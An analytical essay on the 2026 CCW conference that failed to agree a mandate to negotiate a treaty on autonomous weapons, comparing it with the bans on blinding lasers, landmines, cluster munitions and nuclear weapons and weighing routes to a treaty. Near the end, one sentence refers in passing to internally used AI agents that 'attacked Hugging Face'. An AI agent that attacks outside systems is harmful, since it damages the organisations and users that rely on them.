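In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The proposal itself contained no prohibitions, and the talks would have started from the elements that governments had agreed in September. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund, and plainly wants a treaty, but his account of the conference is the most detailed one published.

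Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, offered a slower version on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it allowed fifteen days of negotiation in 2027 and fifteen more in 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the conference, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

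The conference began with Russia objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and blocking the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegations then met informally, partly behind closed doors. On Thursday, Russia also demanded changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Several states outside the CCW could not take part in the negotiations. One was apparently Egypt, which has never ratified the convention and whose delegation shouted at the conference president on the last day, Antena 3 reports.

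Meanwhile, the proposed mandate grew weaker. The table follows the wording that Løvold reports.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations, with a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
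| Friday night | A "protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the terms "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to agree to negotiations of any kind.

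The change of verb matters less than the loss of "protocol", because "elaborate" is an ordinary UN word for drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. Dropping "protocol" left open whether the result would be binding. Even so, the CCW's parties agreed in 2002 to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. But the United States and Russia were willing to accept binding rules on that subject, and both later joined the protocol.

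Under the new mandate, the Group of Governmental Experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a protocol, according to A News. This is some progress, since the previous mandate asked only for elements. But a single state can still object to the text, to a recommendation that it be binding, or to the parties' final decision to adopt a protocol. The work may also take longer than two years. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the previous mandate asked the Group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but the Group finished in September 2026.

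### How many states wanted a treaty, and who stopped it

Press reports give very different figures for support because they count different things:

- On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".
- Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument.
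- Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, which cites Reuters. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the number at nearly 100, and Antena 3, relaying *The Guardian*, at more than 100.
- Over 70 states have said that they are ready to negotiate from the Group's text. Only 42 had said so in September 2025, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records.

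The best estimate is that about 100 governments were pressing for a treaty in November. After the conference, the ICRC cited the 163 states that had called for negotiations on an instrument. That figure is accurate, but the resolution doesn't require the instrument to be binding, and some of those states are not parties to the CCW. Campaigners reach the figure of 130 by adding up statements made over several years.

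Accounts also differ over who blocked a treaty. Campaigners blamed major military powers, including Russia and the United States, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept.

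These accounts are compatible. The United States opposed a commitment to binding rules and proposed a five-year timetable, which Head Topics describes as five years of negotiations and RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* as five years to agree on a mandate. By the last night, other states had conceded so much that the remaining dispute was largely with Russia. Other states may also have objected, since Yeni Şafak reports that the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said "some delegations" had objected to the word "negotiate". If Russia had accepted the two o'clock wording, states would have had a mandate to negotiate prohibitions, but the United States could still have insisted that the result be non-binding.

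*The Guardian*'s account, as Antena 3 relays it, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a new binding law, but says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. In September, France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, according to the United Nations transcript. In November it promoted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions. Calling France an opponent therefore seems too strong. It would probably have joined the majority if the United States had.

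Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She regretted that arguments over procedure had prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention. The ICRC said governments had missed an opportunity. Brazil's ambassador, who also chairs the talks on biological weapons, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere.

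### General Assembly votes from 2023 to 2026

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The full Assembly then votes again, usually in December, with slightly different totals. Its 2023 vote was 152 to four.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on governments' views |
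| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

Support for the resolutions has stayed at about 160 states while the requests in them have become more demanding. Voting for a report in 2023 committed a government to very little, but by 2026 most of the same governments were willing to call for negotiations. India has stopped voting against them. The United States supported the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but opposed them in 2025 and 2026.

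The votes put pressure on the states that object, but they don't give anyone the power to overrule them. Three weeks after 163 states called for negotiations, the CCW's member states could not agree to use the word "negotiations".

Campaigners also cite opinion polls. Løvold reports that in October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94 per cent of respondents in Britain wanted a treaty limiting how armies use AI weapons. People can easily agree with that in principle, so the survey would be more useful if it had also asked whether Britain should accept limits that Russia did not.

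### Blinding lasers and a change of American policy

Four earlier treaties show what governments have achieved with and without the agreement of the main military powers.

| Treaty | How states negotiated it | Parties | Main powers outside it | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | In the CCW, by consensus | 111 | None of the five permanent members of the Security Council | None |
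| Landmines, 1997 | Independent conference that could vote | About 161 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Five, in 2025 and 2026 |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Independent conference that could vote | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | One, in 2025 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | General Assembly conference that could vote | 74 at the end of 2025 | All nine nuclear-armed states | None |

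In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. A Chinese company offered one, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in 1995. Sweden and the ICRC wanted a ban, but the United States at first resisted it. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and six weeks later the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to a protocol banning them.

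The protocol forbids states from using such lasers or transferring them to anyone. It doesn't forbid making them and has no inspectors. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, and accidentally blinding someone with a lawful laser, such as a rangefinder, isn't a breach.

No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a significant scale since then, and China reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000. There have been isolated allegations, such as a report that North Korea, which has not joined the protocol, aimed a laser at American helicopters near the inter-Korean border in 2003.

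The treaty banning blinding lasers has an excellent record, but the treaty is not the only reason for it. Blinding lasers added little to what armies could already do with bullets or dazzling lasers, and commanders did not want their own soldiers blinded. By contrast, autonomous weapons are already in use, and armies expect a great deal from them.

The United States changed its policy before it joined the consensus, so the CCW turned an American decision into an international rule. The CCW may have helped bring about that decision, because its review conference gave the Pentagon a deadline, but Congress and campaigners were also pressing for the change. In twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, American policy has moved further from a treaty.

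The ban's narrow definition also made consensus easier. States could probably agree today to ban autonomous weapons that nobody wants, such as those that meet all five of China's criteria. Such a ban would repeat the procedure of 1995 but protect very few people.

### What the landmine and cluster munition bans achieved

In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus on new limits on landmines that still let armies use most types. In October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments negotiated the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and did not sign after the other states refused.

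The members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Over 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and most have stopped. The Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaign groups, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. The number fell partly because some wars ended and old minefields were cleared, and the treaty helped by encouraging donors to pay for clearance. Wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine later drove the number up to about 6,300 in 2024. Armed groups plant many of the mines that cause these casualties.

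The treaty's effect on states that have not joined it is harder to judge. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and exported none from 1992 until President Biden agreed to supply them to Ukraine in November 2024. Its export ban came five years before the treaty, so the treaty did not start American restraint, though it may have helped to preserve it. Russia, which is also outside the treaty, has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine.

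The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, began in a similar way. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who rejected the American five-year proposal this November, said that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munition ban took after the Oslo meeting.

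By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. No member is known to have used cluster munitions since joining. The ban also affected Textron, the last American manufacturer. In 2016 the United States suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen. Later that year Textron announced that it would stop making them, citing the political climate.

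This influence weakened once a large war began. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine, which is also outside the treaty, has used them too. The United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023. American shipments reportedly passed through Germany, a member of the treaty, and the German government did not stop them.

### Withdrawals by Russia's neighbours

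Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026, and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia and argued they could not renounce a weapon that Russia was free to use against them. They left lawfully under the landmine treaty's exit clause, with six months' notice.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a party at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

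These departures are a serious warning for a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia. Finland and Poland were willing to give up landmines when an invasion seemed unlikely, but changed their minds when it seemed possible. They would probably value autonomous drones more than mines, and might never join a treaty restricting them. Ukraine has seemed open to a CCW protocol, but Russia would have had to accept any decision to adopt one. Ukraine would have much less reason to join a treaty negotiated without Russia.

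About 97 per cent of the landmine treaty's members stayed after the withdrawals, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But most of those states do not expect to fight a large army soon, so their membership shows less about how the treaty would hold up in a war.

### The nuclear weapons ban

The General Assembly voted in December 2016, by 113 votes to 35 with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference on banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers and nearly all their allies stayed away. The conference adopted a treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force in January 2021.

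No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and there is no sign that any has given up a warhead because of it. The world's total number of warheads has fallen since 2017, but only because Russia and the United States have been dismantling retired warheads. The number available for military use has recently risen slightly. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but this has had no obvious effect on production so far.

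Opponents of going ahead without the military powers can point to this as the likely result. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because nearly all the nuclear ban's members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so gave up very little by joining. Brazil, Mexico and Austria have made no such promise about autonomous weapons, and each could buy or build them. Even without the United States and Russia, a treaty would therefore stop some armies from acquiring weapons they could otherwise have had.

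### Three routes to a treaty

The first route is a CCW protocol. Governments can work through the new mandate and hope that the objectors change their minds by 2028. Panama mentioned a more confrontational option in September. Under article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (now 65) can have the UN Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots says 66 parties are ready to negotiate from the Group's text.

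Not all 66 would necessarily vote to override Russia and the United States, but the larger number that want binding rules leaves some margin. A majority can start negotiations under article 8, but adopting the final text would be harder, and it isn't clear that a majority could do it. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and they adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia could argue that it still had a veto. Supporters could reply that the conference may set its own rules, and that the Vienna Convention allows a two-thirds vote at international conferences.

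The second route is a conference convened by the General Assembly, as it did for nuclear weapons. A resolution on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. Campaigners count 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. If all of them voted for a conference, it would go ahead even if the other 63 members voted against it. Some of the 130 would probably hesitate, because they have called for a treaty inside the CCW. The Assembly would also have to decide whether the conference could vote, since under a consensus rule any state could still block a treaty.

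A conference of this kind could include more than 60 UN members that are outside the CCW, including Egypt and Nigeria, which have both called for negotiations or rules on autonomous weapons. States could also seek consensus first and hold a vote if that fails. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference on the arms trade. A few days later, supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to three. Russia and China both abstained. Russia has never joined the treaty, but China joined in 2020, which shows that a state may later accept a treaty it did not vote for.

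The third route is an independent treaty, like the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. It needs no UN vote, but at least one government has to host the talks, pay much of the cost of organising them and accept that the United States will be displeased. Only governments that share the aim need to attend, so the negotiators can work quickly and agree on stronger rules. They could, for example, include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people even if Russia objected. But the treaty would bind only the governments that join, and those are the ones that least need persuading.

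### The case for staying in the CCW

South Africa told the preparatory meeting in September that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions between states. It wants countries with different military capabilities and security interests to negotiate together. South Korea also stressed the need to involve all major states. India warned against parallel mandates and rules, and Russia said discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

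Parallel rules would cause practical problems for allies. If Germany joined an independent treaty and the United States did not, a German officer in a joint headquarters might be asked to mark out a search area for American autonomous drones. The treaty would have to specify whether he could do so. The cluster munition treaty lets members fight alongside non-members as long as they don't use the weapons themselves or expressly ask for them when the choice of weapon is theirs. A similar rule would keep military alliances working, but it would leave the American drones in use.

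India and Russia also have an interest in staying. Neither wants a binding treaty now, and the CCW is the only one of the three forums where either can block one. South Africa, by contrast, wants a clear mandate to negotiate, and told the September meeting that going back to general discussion would be hard to justify. The November decision weakens South Africa's argument more than India's, because South Africa wanted the military powers to take part so that they would help write the rules, and they have instead used the talks to avoid deciding whether there will be any.

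Unlike the other routes, the CCW still offers a chance to regulate armies that are developing autonomous weapons on a large scale, if the United States, Russia, China and India all accept even a modest protocol. For example, a rule requiring commanders to limit the area and duration of each mission could protect more civilians if those four countries obeyed it than a complete ban that covered none of them. But nothing that Russia or the United States did in November makes it seem likely that all four will accept such a protocol by 2028.

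### What a treaty could do without the military powers

The landmine and cluster munition bans put some pressure on states that did not join because the weapons were easy to recognise. A cluster bomb leaves bomblets in a field, and a journalist can photograph the maker's name on the casing. An autonomous drone usually leaves the same wreckage as a piloted one, so it would be harder to shame a government for using it. Companies would also face less pressure, since many of the parts and much of the software have civilian uses.

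The effect of an independent treaty would therefore depend largely on which arms producers joined. If Britain, France, Germany and South Korea were members, the treaty would cover important manufacturers, and companies elsewhere might design weapons that met its rules so that they could sell to those countries. In September, all four governments preferred to work within the CCW. A treaty without them would include many countries that buy weapons but few that design the most advanced ones.

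Going ahead without the objectors would achieve less for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Mexico can renounce autonomous weapons that it could otherwise buy, but it has no frontier AI developer to restrain. The United States and China have about nine tenths of the world's AI computing capacity. A treaty among the other countries would have to work mainly by closing their markets to companies that did not meet its standards. This might influence how companies test the models they sell abroad, but it would do little about the systems they train and use internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

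### Negotiating in both places

Supporters of a treaty can pursue both routes. After Norway began its talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on them in the CCW, presumably because it preferred a treaty it could influence to one written without it. A credible plan for a separate treaty on autonomous weapons might have a similar effect before 2028.

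The CCW talks on cluster munitions, however, ended badly. By November 2011, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, which the United States said made up about a third of its stockpile. Around 50 states, most of them members of the stronger treaty, used the consensus rule to block the draft because it would have given legal cover to newer cluster munitions. Russia used the same rule in 2026 to block a mandate. Without the protocol, Russia and the United States remained free to use weapons it would have banned, and both later drew on their old stocks for the war in Ukraine.
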